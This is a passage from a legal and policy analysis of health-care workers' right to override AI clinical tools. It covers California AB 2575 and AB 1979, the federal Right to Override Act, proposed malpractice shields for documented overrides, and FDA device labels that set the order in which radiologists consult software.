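The second part of AB 2575 concerned lawsuits by patients. A superseding cause is a later event that the law treats as the cause of the harm in place of an earlier wrong, so the earlier wrongdoer owes nothing. For example, a builder who leaves a pit uncovered is liable if a pedestrian trips and falls in. But if a stranger throws the pedestrian in, a court may decide that the stranger's act was a superseding cause, because the builder had no reason to expect it.

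Suppose an AI tool wrongly rates a patient as low risk, and the nurse doesn't override it. The developer could argue that the nurse had the last chance to prevent the harm, and that her failure to do so was a superseding cause, which would relieve the developer of liability. California law already stops developers and users of AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, which gives them more reason to blame the nurse. AB 2575 would have barred anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the tool from arguing that her failure to override it was a superseding cause.

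The developer could still have argued that the nurse shared the fault. If the patient lost $1 million and a jury put 60% of the fault on the nurse and 40% on the developer, the developer's share would be $400,000. If the nurse's failure counted as a superseding cause, the developer's share would be zero. The developer could also have disputed causation or pointed to clear warnings about the tool's limits.

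The clause in AB 2575 would have mattered more for doctors than for nurses. A hospital has to pay for an employed nurse's negligence anyway, so it gains little by blaming her. But California bars most hospitals from employing doctors directly, so a hospital could try to shift a whole claim onto an independent doctor. That attempt might fail even without AB 2575, because it is by now foreseeable that professionals will accept wrong AI output. I expect the clause would have changed few verdicts, though it would have spared patients from having to argue the point.

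### Arguments for and against, and the veto

Ortega argued that employers were pressing health workers to defer to systems that may be opaque, wrong or biased, and that workers risked blame when they followed bad recommendations. The union National Nurses United said the bill would make it harder for developers and deployers to avoid accountability.

Opponents of AB 2575 included hospitals, health plans, and the California Medical Association, which represents doctors. Their letter, *Vote NO on AB 2575* (California Hospital Association, 2026), warned that workers could override AI without review, and that hospitals would risk liability if they used peer review or discipline to deal with a clinician's mistake. The California Hospital Association's bill tracker, *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)*, describes a ban on adverse action "even when a patient is harmed".

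This overstates what the final text would have done, since a hospital could still have disciplined a nurse for careless work or for breaking an ordinary policy. But the hospital might have had to justify doing so to a state official, and some hospitals would probably have overlooked poor decisions to avoid this. The letter also predates the last three amendments and includes objections to disclosure duties that legislators later removed.

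Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he signed seven of the nine AI bills that unions had pushed for, and that the two he vetoed both concerned health care workers. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), Newsom objected that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards beyond the office's expertise. His veto message did not discuss the superseding-cause clause, so it is unclear whether he would have signed that clause as a separate bill.

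The drafters had tried to avoid this problem. The final text did not require the Commissioner to decide whether a worker had met the standard of care, and the Commissioner's findings would not have settled a malpractice case. The Commissioner could have decided many disputes using ordinary employment evidence, such as whether the manager had punished other nurses for the same decision when there was no alert. But if a hospital said it suspended a nurse because her override was dangerous, the Commissioner could hardly judge whether that was an excuse without considering whether the override was in fact dangerous. So Newsom's objection has some force. A future bill could let the Commissioner ask the nursing board for an opinion.

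### California AB 1979

Newsom signed AB 1979 on the same day. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when AI output informs a patient's care. They also may not use AI to independently do clinical work that the law reserves for licensed people, or to direct unlicensed staff in doing it.

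An earlier version of the bill was much stricter. According to the California State Assembly's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), it required hospitals to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on AI output and that a professional actually exercised independent judgment before approving a decision. The California Hospital Association called this unenforceable, partly because the duty fell on the hospital instead of the clinician. The association became neutral after the bill was amended.

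AB 1979, as enacted, protects a professional's freedom to make the final decision, but it doesn't require anyone to form a view before seeing the AI output. A hospital whose doctors approved every AI recommendation without reading it may therefore comply as long as the doctors could have disagreed, though it would probably have broken the law under the bill's earlier version.

Enforcement is also limited. The state's medical boards handle violations by physicians. Other licensing boards can seek an injunction if a violation amounts to practising without a license, for example if a clinic lets AI diagnose patients on its own. The law doesn't assign anyone to act against a hospital that only makes overriding difficult, though it leaves agencies' existing powers in place. It doesn't ban retaliation, give workers or patients an express right to sue, or define what steps are reasonable.

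Reasonable steps would probably include a written policy that staff may override the AI tool, training on its limits, and enough time to question its output. A hospital that took these steps but punished nurses for using their judgment would have trouble calling them reasonable.

Another law Newsom signed stops employers from relying only on AI to discipline or fire someone, according to *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The law could help a nurse whom software flagged for overriding AI too often, but a manager could still review her record and punish her for the overrides.

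### The federal Right to Override Act

The *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997), which U.S. Senator Ed Markey introduced in October 2025, would go much further. Congress has not passed it, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The bill would require every health care employer that uses AI or other decision-support software to have a policy that lets professionals promptly override an output when they judge this appropriate for the patient. Employers would have to tell staff about the policy and train them in how the software works, what its limits are and when to override it. Each employer would also need a committee that meets at least once a quarter, with at least as many non-managers as managers, including any union representatives.

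The bill defines punishment broadly to include dismissal, worse shifts, poor appraisals and the loss of admitting privileges, which allow an independent doctor to treat patients at a hospital. Such a doctor might not have counted as a worker with an employer under AB 2575.

The bill would bar employers from sharing override data about an identifiable professional. A manager could not, for example, circulate a table of who disagrees with the AI most often. The ban could also obstruct useful monitoring, such as a department's counts of each radiologist's helpful and harmful switches. The bill allows employers to review how well the AI performs, but it has no clear exception for peer review of a clinician. In a department with three radiologists, even group figures might identify someone.

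There are exceptions for telling patients about decisions in their care and for legal proceedings over malpractice, negligence or other violations of law. A patient's lawyer might therefore obtain override data that the employer could not share internally.

The Department of Health and Human Services would enforce the rules on policies and data. The Department of Labor would handle retaliation, with penalties of up to $76,987 per violation and ten times that for repeat violations. State attorneys general could also sue, and so could professionals who suffered retaliation, even if they had agreed to take disputes to private arbitration.

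| | AB 2575, final text | AB 1979 | Right to Override Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed | In force from 1 January 2027 | Not passed |
| People covered | Workers giving direct patient care | Licensed providers | Health professionals, including doctors with admitting privileges and staff who decide insurance coverage |
| Software covered | AI | AI | AI and rule-based tools |
| Notice of right to override | No | No | Yes |
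| Retaliation ban | Yes, if the override or reliance was the only reason | No | Yes, for overrides and for complaints |
| Main enforcer | Labor Commissioner | Professional licensing boards | Two federal departments, states and the professionals themselves |
| Patients' claims | Would have barred the superseding-cause defense | No express rule | Expressly leaves malpractice claims alone |

### A nurse who overrides a sepsis alert

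Suppose a nurse at a California hospital is looking after a 74-year-old man with heart failure. The hospital's AI flags probable sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours. Hospital protocol tells nurses to start intravenous fluids whenever this alert appears. The nurse thinks his breathlessness comes from his heart failure and that the fluids could flood his lungs. She withholds them, records why and leaves a message for the doctor, who doesn't call back for four hours. The next morning, her manager suspends her for three shifts for ignoring the alert. That night the man goes into septic shock, and his kidneys fail.

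If AB 2575 had become law, she would have had a strong complaint. The manager gave only one reason for the suspension, and a protocol that makes nurses obey an alert would not have counted as a policy she had to follow. But if the manager had suspended her for breaking a separate policy that required her to reach a doctor within 30 minutes, she would probably have lost. The superseding-cause clause would not have applied, because it concerned failures to override and she did override.

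Under AB 1979, a nurse who loses shifts after overriding an AI system can argue that the hospital failed to preserve her ability to use her judgment, but the law gives her no procedure for getting the shifts back. The nursing board licenses her but does not license the hospital.

She might have no case under either California bill if the alert simply goes off when temperature and pulse pass fixed limits. Both bills define AI as a system that infers how to generate its outputs, and a fixed rule may not meet that definition.

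Under the Right to Override Act, the type of alert would not matter. Her protection would depend on what she judged appropriate at the time, so the patient's later decline would not remove it. If she complained to the Department of Labor, she would need to show only that the override contributed to her suspension. The hospital would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have suspended her anyway. If she sued instead, a court could award up to $7,200 for $2,400 in lost pay, between $5,000 and $20,000 in statutory damages, and her legal costs.

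The federal bill is more open than AB 2575 to the objection that it would protect bad overrides, because it doesn't list duties that workers must still meet and relies heavily on the professional's own judgment. A hospital might have to pay for the harm from a careless override but be unable to discipline the person responsible.

None of the three would stop the patient from suing for malpractice. His lawyers would ask whether a careful nurse would have withheld the fluids, and whether she would have waited four hours for a doctor. Neither her good faith nor a win against her employer would settle either question. The hospital would normally pay if she had been negligent, but the nursing board could also investigate her. Protecting her from the patient's claim would take a liability shield, which is a different kind of law.

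The suspension could also damage the hospital's defense. If its lawyers argued that withholding fluids was reasonable, the patient's lawyers would want to show the jury the letter in which her manager called it unreasonable.

### How a court might use AB 1979

California courts let employees sue if their employer fires them in violation of an important public policy set out in a statute. If the hospital had fired the nurse, she could argue that AB 1979 establishes such a policy. The hospital would reply that the legislature put the ban on retaliation in a different bill, which the governor vetoed. No court has ruled on this question. Her claim would be weaker for a suspension than for a firing.

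AB 1979 may be more useful to a patient whose nurse was afraid to override the AI. Suppose a second nurse hears about the suspension. A month later, the alert fires for a woman with heart failure, and he gives her fluids although he doubts she has sepsis. Her lungs fill with fluid, and she dies.

Her family could argue that the hospital broke AB 1979 by punishing overrides. In California, breaking a statute can create a presumption of negligence if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of harm. The presumption may add little, because "reasonable steps" is close to what negligence law already requires. But AB 1979 places the duty directly on the hospital, and the first nurse's suspension would be evidence of a breach. The family would still have to prove causation, probably with the second nurse's testimony that he would have withheld the fluids if he had not feared for his job.

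A hospital can reduce this risk by asking, before it disciplines anyone for an override, whether it would have disciplined them for the same decision without the alert. The answer may well be yes if a nurse failed to examine the patient or call a doctor, but it should be no if she only disagreed with the software.

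## Shielding documented overrides from malpractice liability

A professional whose employer cannot punish her for overriding an AI can still lose a lawsuit to the patient. Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* were wary of the legal risk when their assessment differs from the AI's. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes the prospect of liability for ignoring AI as a source of pressure to defer to it. A liability shield would give a doctor who overrode the AI and recorded a good reason some legal protection if the patient came to harm.

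### What a shield could do

| Form | Effect | Who pays if the override was careless but well documented? |
|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | The patient cannot sue the professional | Nobody, unless the hospital stays liable |
| Presumption of reasonable care | The court assumes the override was reasonable until the patient proves otherwise | The professional |
| Higher burden of proof | The patient needs stronger evidence, or must prove worse conduct than negligence | The professional, but only in the clearest cases |
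| Excluding the AI output from evidence | Jurors never learn that the AI disagreed | The professional, if the patient can win without that evidence |
| Moving liability | The patient claims against the hospital or the AI's maker | The hospital or the maker |

A presumption of reasonable care changes little unless the law also raises the burden of proof, because the patient already has to prove breach. Georgia has raised that burden for emergency care, where patients must prove gross negligence by clear and convincing evidence, a much stricter test than "more likely than not". Georgia's law does not address AI, but a legislature could copy it for overrides.

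Excluding the AI output would remove the penalty that Bernstein and Baird's mock jurors imposed on the radiologist for missing a brain bleed that the AI had found. But the doctor's note explaining why she dismissed a flag would be useless, because jurors couldn't hear about the flag. A patient whose cancer the AI had correctly marked would also lose some of the best evidence in the case.

### Who has proposed one

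No American bill from 2025 or 2026 appears to limit a professional's liability to the patient in return for documenting an override. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) counted about 20 state bills on liability for AI tools, none of which had passed by the middle of the year. One would have extended malpractice to "negligent or excessive reliance on AI", which would make overriding the AI relatively safer, but only because agreeing with it would carry more legal risk.

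The Mississippi Legislature's proposed *Mississippi Medical Judgment Protection Act* (2026) would have let clinicians reject any AI output without giving a reason. They would have signed electronically to accept or reject each suggestion that materially contributed to a diagnosis, order or treatment plan. The bill's safe harbor protected hospitals and clinicians only from penalties for breaking the Act itself, and another clause ruled out any new limit on civil liability. The bill died in committee on 3 February, two weeks after its introduction (BillTrack50, 2026).

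The Right to Override Act, still before the U.S. Congress, expressly leaves patients free to sue over an override. Its drafters evidently considered a liability shield and decided against it, or at least wanted to reassure patients' lawyers.

Medical associations have mostly asked legislators to shift liability from doctors to others. The American Medical Association's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), a resolution that reprints the association's existing policy, would place liability on whoever mandates an AI system if the mandate prevents doctors from reducing the risk. Makers of autonomous AI would be liable for its failures. Doctors would not be liable for a tool's performance if they had no reason to suspect a problem with it, which would help those who followed bad advice but not those who rejected good advice.

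The same is true of the policy in the Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA Task Force on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Summary Report and Recommendations* (2026), which would make physicians liable "only for their own clinical decision making". An override is a doctor's own clinical decision, so she would remain liable for it. The task force also warns that developers use licensing contracts to disclaim liability. A legislature that moved liability to developers would therefore have to stop them from passing it back to hospitals by contract.

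A more concrete proposal would protect AI companies. Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from a policy group in Texas, would license companies to provide care through AI. During a supervised trial period, it would cap the damages a company in substantial compliance owes for pain and suffering and other non-economic losses. The company would lose the cap for gross negligence or recklessness, and would still owe the patient's economic losses in full. The cap would not cover a human doctor who disagrees with the AI. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced bills based on the institute's model in 2026, but both legislatures adjourned without passing them.

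### Maine and Oregon

The nearest precedent is the safe harbor for doctors who follow clinical guidelines. Maine tried one in the 1990s, adopting 20 guidelines in anesthesia, emergency medicine, obstetrics and gynecology, and radiology. From 1992, doctors who had signed up could defend against a malpractice claim by proving that they had followed the relevant guideline. A patient could not use a doctor's departure from the guideline to prove negligence.

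Most eligible doctors joined, but they reportedly raised the defense only once before the project ended in 1999. The state's insurance regulator found no measurable effect on claims, settlement costs or premiums.

*Greatest Impact of Safe Harbor Rule May Be to Improve Patient Safety, Not Reduce Liability Claims Paid by Physicians* (Kachalia et al., 2014) suggests why. The study reviewed 266 Oregon claims from 2002 to 2009 and estimated that a guideline safe harbor would have changed the outcome in the doctor's favor in about 1% of them, or roughly three claims. Such a safe harbor matters only if a guideline covers the disputed decision, the doctor followed it, and the doctor would otherwise have lost. Few claims meet all those conditions, partly because a doctor who followed a good guideline usually has a strong defense already.

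A shield for overrides would run into the same problem. It would help only if the doctor saw the AI output, rejected it, recorded a proper reason and would have lost the lawsuit without the shield. It would also have a weaker justification than Maine's rule, because a panel of experts approved Maine's guidelines before anyone relied on them, whereas a doctor writes her own reason for an override and nobody checks it until something goes wrong.

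The Oregon estimate is inconclusive because it measures changes in case outcomes, not in doctors' behavior. Doctors who felt safer might override bad advice more often even if the shield rarely decided a case. Maine's doctors valued the protection enough to sign up for it, but the project produced little evidence that the protection changed much else.

### How much jurors penalize an override

A liability shield is more useful if jurors treat overrides unfairly. Tobia and colleagues designed their chemotherapy experiment to test whether jurors favor doctors who follow AI, doctors who give standard care, both or neither. The results best fit the hypothesis that jurors favor both, and 77% of participants rated both following the AI and giving standard care at or above the midpoint for importance.

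The most useful comparison for a shield is between two doctors who gave the same usual dose, one on the AI's advice and the other against it. The later replication, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, allows the same comparison for three more groups. These are average ratings of how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7:

| Who rated the doctor | Usual dose, AI agreed | Usual dose, AI overridden | Penalty for overriding |
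|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 1.22 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 0.42 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 0.30 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 0.24 |

The American penalty fell by about two-thirds in three years. Tobia and colleagues had instead predicted that the legal incentive to accept AI advice would strengthen as AI became more common. The two surveys are not perfectly comparable, because the researchers reworded the question and excluded nearly half the American participants in the second survey, compared with about a third in the first. Attitudes may also have changed again since 2023.

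Among German physicians, the penalty was small enough to be due to chance. This matters because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint themselves. If those experts are already fair to doctors who override AI, a shield adds little in Germany, though American jurors may need more guidance.

None of these experiments tested how much of the penalty a good note would remove. Researchers could test this inexpensively by showing mock jurors the same override with or without a recorded reason, and telling half of each group about a liability shield. If the note removed most of the penalty, legislators could leave the law unchanged.

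### Who would lose

A shield could leave an injured patient without compensation. A careful override already defeats a negligence claim, at least in theory, because the doctor has not breached the duty of care. Immunity therefore changes the result only for careful doctors whom a jury would wrongly find liable and for careless doctors who kept good records. The law is meant to protect the careful doctors, but whenever it protects a careless one, a patient with a valid claim goes uncompensated. No study shows which group is larger.

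One reply is to separate compensation from blame. New Zealand does this through a public scheme that covers treatment injuries generally, without proof of negligence. A less ambitious reform would keep the hospital liable and protect only the individual clinician.

Doctors might also complete the paperwork without thinking through their reasons for an override. The Saudi doctors who typed "CCCC" to get past drug alerts had no legal incentive to write anything better. If the law rewarded better explanations, hospitals would soon supply templates, and a language model can draft a plausible, patient-specific reason in seconds. A legislature should therefore require evidence that is harder to fake, such as facts that match the patient's file and follow-up that took place.

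Protecting overrides alone could also encourage doctors to reject good advice. In Roser and colleagues' study, endoscopists made 86 helpful switches to the AI's answer and 20 harmful ones. If a liability shield had persuaded them to keep their own answer whenever the AI disagreed, they would have made none of these switches. A fairer rule would protect reasoned decisions to follow the AI on the same terms as reasoned decisions to override it.

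The existing law may be good enough. In England, a doctor who overrides an AI for a specific reason that competent colleagues would defend can already rely on *Bolam* and *Bolitho*, and in the NHS the trust pays if she loses. Supporters of a shield can answer that this protection may come only after years of litigation, and that fear of being sued affects decisions even when the doctor would win. But a new law would also lead to litigation over whether a note was specific enough and whether a bad decision was reckless or merely careless.

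### A model clause

The least harmful version would protect the individual and preserve the patient's claim against the organization. It could read as follows:

1. A professional who overrides or follows an AI output is not personally liable for that decision if:
   - she recorded a reason specific to the patient, and the system stamped the time, before anyone knew the outcome;
   - the patient's file or her own examination supports the facts in that reason;
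   - she arranged the follow-up that a careful colleague would have arranged, and did her own part of it;
   - she did not act recklessly, meaning that she did not knowingly take a serious and unjustified risk.
2. The hospital or practice where she was working remains liable to the patient for her negligence, whether or not it employs her, and cannot recover the money from her.
3. A missing or inadequate record removes this protection but does not by itself prove negligence.
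4. If a party tells the court what the AI output was, the court must also hear how often such outputs are wrong in similar patients, where anyone knows.

The third paragraph draws on Maine's one-way rule, so that a busy doctor who writes nothing is no worse off than today. Licensing boards could still discipline a doctor who was protected from damages.

Suppose a 72-year-old woman has an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, and the AI recommends starting a blood thinner today. Her doctor declines and writes at 11:05: "Bleeding stomach ulcer treated six days ago. Gastroenterologist advises waiting. Decision on blood thinner booked for day 14." Three days later she has a stroke. Her file confirms the ulcer and the phone call with the gastroenterologist, and the review was booked, so the clause prevents her family from suing the doctor. They can still sue the hospital, which would pay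 any damages with or without the clause, but they would probably lose because experts could readily defend a short delay after a serious bleed.

A second doctor gets the same recommendation for a man who has never had a serious bleed. She picks "bleeding risk, will review" from a menu but never reviews him, and four months later he has a stroke. The clause doesn't protect her because her reason would fit almost anyone taking a blood thinner, the file doesn't support it, and she didn't do the review. Her unkept promise will also help his lawyers, as the unperformed monitoring in Slight and colleagues' study could have done.

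The clause changes who pays only in cases between these two. If the second doctor had truthfully recorded that the man had one nosebleed last winter, and had arranged proper follow-up, a court might find that relying on this reason was negligent but not reckless. The hospital would then pay instead of her. The Oregon figures suggest such cases would be rare.

American hospitals would still object, since many of the doctors who practice in them are independent and carry their own insurance. A hospital that had to pay damages for these doctors' overrides would also have more reason to insist that they follow the AI. A legislature that adopted the clause would therefore need to ban retaliation against doctors who override it.

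## Setting the order of work through device labels and intended use

A liability shield helps a doctor only after a patient has been harmed, but a device regulator can act earlier by letting a company sell its software only for use at a stated point in the doctor's work. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did this in 1998 when it first approved mammography software, with label instructions for radiologists to read the films first and look at the computer's marks afterward. In 2017 the agency approved software for radiologists to use while they read.

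### How a label can fix a workflow

To sell a medical device in the United States, a company has to state the device's intended use. According to Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026), FDA classifies software by that statement and asks for more evidence as the risk rises. The company cannot advertise the device for a substantially different use without returning to the agency.

A restriction on one product tends to carry over to later ones. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The two devices must have the same intended use, so a company that wants to drop the restriction may need a slower and more expensive route.

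### Second-look software

FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record describes the ImageChecker M1000, the product approved in 1998, as a way to reduce "observational oversights". FDA approved a rival, Second Look, in 2002 on nearly the same terms, and its *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002) sets out the order of work. The radiologist reads the films in the usual way and decides whether the patient needs more tests. The radiologist turns to a printout of the software's marks only "after the initial reading has been completed", then either looks again at the marked spots on the films or, if there are none, finishes.

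This is an unaided first read without a locked record of the first decision. Staff put the printout in the woman's folder before the radiologist opened it, so nothing physically stopped the radiologist from starting with the marks.

The evidence for Second Look depended on radiologists following the label. Researchers ran the software on 177 old mammograms in which the original radiologist had missed a cancer, and it marked 62.7% of them. They estimated that using it would reduce missed cancers by at least 26.2%. That estimate adds the software's catches to what radiologists had already found, so it holds only if they keep searching as carefully as they did without it. FDA's assurance that the software would not cause more missed cancers likewise applied only when it was "used as labeled."

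In *Actual versus intended use of CAD systems in the clinical environment* (2006), Zheng, Chough and colleagues observed ten experienced radiologists reading 635 mammograms with computer-aided detection (CAD) software. Most used it almost as a "pre-screening" tool for microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer. When the software had marked a cluster, they searched the complete set of images for others in fewer than 15% of cases. Three radiologists did most of the careful searching, and these three believed they were slower than their colleagues. Most radiologists often dismissed the software's marks for masses.

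The group was small, and people may behave better than usual when watched. Still, the difference between calcifications and masses makes sense, because finding calcifications meant going over every film with a magnifying glass, and people are glad to hand such tedious work to a machine.

By 2016, more than 92% of US facilities with digital mammography used CAD, according to *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology*, although several studies had found that it did not improve accuracy. Off-label use may partly explain the lack of improvement, since software meant to supplement a full search adds little when it replaces part of that search. The marks were also usually wrong, and in one study cited in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, radiologists rejected 97.4% of them.

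Money helps explain why CAD spread anyway. Donald Berry of the MD Anderson Cancer Center, quoted in AuntMinnie's *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*, pointed out that Medicare paid $16.50 for its use in 2008. He also thought radiologists took comfort, perhaps wrongly, from the marks.

### Concurrent software and faster reading

FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2017) covers PowerLook Tomo Detection, software "intended to be used concurrently by radiologists while reading" 3D mammograms. It was then the only concurrent computer-aided detection software for mammography. PowerLook finds up to five suspicious areas in each 3D image and blends them into a 2D overview image so the radiologist can go straight to them.

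Its maker, iCAD, had 20 radiologists read 240 cases with and without the software. The company aimed to show that the radiologists read faster with the software and were not appreciably less accurate. Reading time fell by 29.2%, or about 20 seconds a case, which would save about 54 hours over 10,000 cases. The main accuracy score, on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, rose from 0.841 to 0.850, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

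Second-look software can only add time, by up to 20% in most of the Second Look cases. A company selling to overstretched departments therefore has a reason to prefer a concurrent label. iCAD also did not have to show that radiologists found more cancers.

The study may slightly overstate the software's benefit. The radiologists knew they were being timed and that the product was supposed to make them faster, and the analysis counted a fast wrong reading as time saved. But there was little sign of over-reliance where one might have expected it. PowerLook cannot detect calcifications, and for the 13 cancers visible only as calcifications, the radiologists' average sensitivity was 88.1% without the software and 87.3% with it, a difference of about two readings out of 260. They probably knew to look for calcifications themselves, though, so this does not show what happens when the software misses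 a mass it should have found.

The FDA recognized that radiologists might "rely too heavily on the absence of CAD findings", but considered this risk mitigated because the radiologist always makes the final decision. This is a weak safeguard because the readers whom the AI misled in Taib and colleagues' study also made the final decision.

FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) moved mammography software from class III, the strictest category, to class II, which lets companies use the less demanding 510(k) procedure for new products.

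### Triage software

Triage software is allowed to change which patient a specialist looks at first, but not to diagnose. FDA authorized the first product of this type, Viz.ai's ContaCT, in 2018. ContaCT analyzes brain scans for signs of a blocked large artery, a common cause of stroke, and alerts a specialist by phone when it finds them. According to FDA's announcement, the decision created a new device class, which later products with the same intended use could join through a simpler review process.

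The cmTriage software puts the word "Suspicious" beside some mammograms in the radiologist's worklist and leaves the others blank. Under its clearance (FDA, 2019), it may not remove images from the list, and radiologists may not use it "in lieu of full patient evaluation" or rely on it "to make or confirm diagnosis". The phrase about diagnosis also appears in the ContaCT label.

A blank still gives the radiologist information about the case. At its default setting, cmTriage has a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 76.3%. If 50 women in 10,000 have cancer, it flags about 2,400 women, of whom 46 or 47 have cancer. Only three or four of the other 7,600 do, so a radiologist who sees a blank knows before opening the images that the chance of cancer has fallen from one in 200 to about one in 2,200. The label prohibits her from relying on that knowledge, but she still has it when she reads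 the images. The label appears to let a department hide the column during a first read, since it leaves use of the flags up to the radiologist.

Some doctors using the stroke tools apparently did not know about the restriction. FDA reported signs of this from real-world use in a 2022 letter to health care providers, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*. The agency warned that a scan with no flag can still show a blocked artery, that some products were never tested on every artery in the brain, and that misuse could lead to injury or death.

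### Decision support that FDA does not regulate

Some software has no FDA label at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision-support software from device regulation if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns such as heart tracings.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
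3. It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition comes closest to protecting independent judgment. In a set of FDA slides, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain that the agency considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is, because people rely on software more when they have no time to think. An alert for sepsis or stroke therefore remains a device even if it uses only ordinary patient records.

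FDA published new guidance on the four conditions on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) replaces a stricter version from 2022. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, compare the two:

| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Software gives one recommendation instead of a list | Regulated device | FDA will not enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
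| Software gives a risk score for a disease | Regulated device | FDA will not enforce the rules for some scores, such as future heart risk, but will for a 24-hour prediction |
| Urgent decisions | Mainly a reason to fail condition 3 | Mainly a reason to fail condition 4 |
| Explanation for the user | Extensive detail about the algorithm | A summary suited to the user, with the most relevant information first |

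A doctor can accept a single answer without making the choice that a list would require, so the revision relaxes the rules where anchoring is probably strongest. A shorter explanation might help, because more doctors will read it. But a summary of how a company built and tested a model does not show why the model recommended a particular drug for a particular patient. The doctor can usefully check the recommendation against the patient's file and the guidelines, but the test does not require her to do so or to form her own view first.

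One of the agency's examples does give companies that want to avoid regulation a reason to let the radiologist read the image first. Software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a suggested diagnosis can escape enforcement, but software that analyzes the image itself cannot.

Products that benefit from this leniency are still legally devices, and Gonzalez and Newberger point out that FDA could withdraw the leniency. They also ask whether the agency put innovation ahead of patient safety, since risk scores that haven't been properly validated can be dangerous. Hospitals will therefore receive more tools with no authorized order of work and will have to choose one themselves.

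### What FDA cannot do

FDA approved CAD products with labels that describe radiologists interpreting mammograms before seeing the CAD marks, but it does not require radiologists to work in that order. Under federal law, the agency's device powers do not limit a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device for any condition. FDA can act against a company that promotes a second-look tool for reading first, but it cannot discipline a radiologist who uses one that way. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* reflects a common misunderstanding when it states that FDA "requires radiologists to review and interpret" mammograms before seeing CAD marks.

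The agency could avoid this problem by authorizing only software that hides its output until the radiologist has entered a decision. That would be far more effective than a written instruction, though some radiologists would still enter token decisions.

### Intended purpose in Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, defines a device's "intended purpose" as the use that the maker describes in the label, instructions, sales materials and clinical evaluation. Anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market can take on the maker's legal duties. A hospital that formally adopted a triage tool as its diagnostic reader might fall under this rule.

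The AI Act goes further than American law by placing a duty on the organization using the system. Hospitals will have to take appropriate measures to ensure that they use high-risk AI according to its instructions. For AI built into medical devices, this duty applies from 2 August 2028. A breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, although each country decides how far public bodies can be fined.

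Instructions that require an unaided first read would then bind European hospitals in a way that FDA labels do not bind American ones. But the manufacturer writes the instructions, and a manufacturer that markets its device as a way to save time is unlikely to require an unaided first read.

### Departing from the label in a negligence claim

American courts have mostly dealt with this question in cases about drugs. In *Mulder v. Parke Davis* (1970), the Supreme Court of Minnesota held that departing from a maker's clear instructions is prima facie evidence of negligence if medical testimony shows that the departure caused the harm. The doctor then has to explain the departure or risk losing. In *Ramon v. Farr* (1989), the Supreme Court of Utah declined to go that far and treated the instructions as something jurors may consider, usually alongside expert evidence about what a careful doctor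 would have done. Most states are closer to Utah's position, and an English court would probably take a similar view. Neither case was about when someone should look at a computer's marks.

Suppose a radiologist in Minnesota opens the marks from a second-look tool as soon as a mammogram appears. The tool has marked a cluster of calcium specks in the right breast. She examines it, correctly decides that it is harmless, and reports the mammogram as normal 25 seconds after opening it. A year later the patient has cancer in her left breast. Experts can see a cluster there on the old images, which the tool did not mark.

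The patient's lawyers can show the jury a label with an instruction to read the images before consulting the software, and a log proving that the radiologist did not. The radiologist could answer that many of her colleagues work the same way, which Zheng and colleagues' observations would support, and that FDA has approved concurrent reading for other products. The lawyers would reply that iCAD tested its software for concurrent reading and nobody had tested hers that way. In England, her experts would need a reason that satisfies *Bolitho*, and saving time is a poor one unless they can show that other patients benefited.

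Causation is harder for the patient to prove. She has to show that the radiologist would probably have found the second cluster if she had read the images before seeing the software's marks, and the experiments on reading order do not establish that. A panel that read the old images blind could again help the patient. Her lawyers could also argue that the radiologist never searched the left breast properly, which would be careless in any reading order. The label would then mainly help explain why the radiologist stopped looking. AuntMinnie's *CAD marks to save or not to save* warns that a later version of the software may mark different spots, so rerunning it might not show which marks the radiologist saw.

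If the hospital had set its screens to show the marks immediately, the patient would have a stronger claim against the hospital, since the radiologist may never have seen the label. A hospital that let doctors rule out a stroke when a stroke tool gave no alert would be even more exposed to liability, because FDA warned providers about that risk in its 2022 letter.

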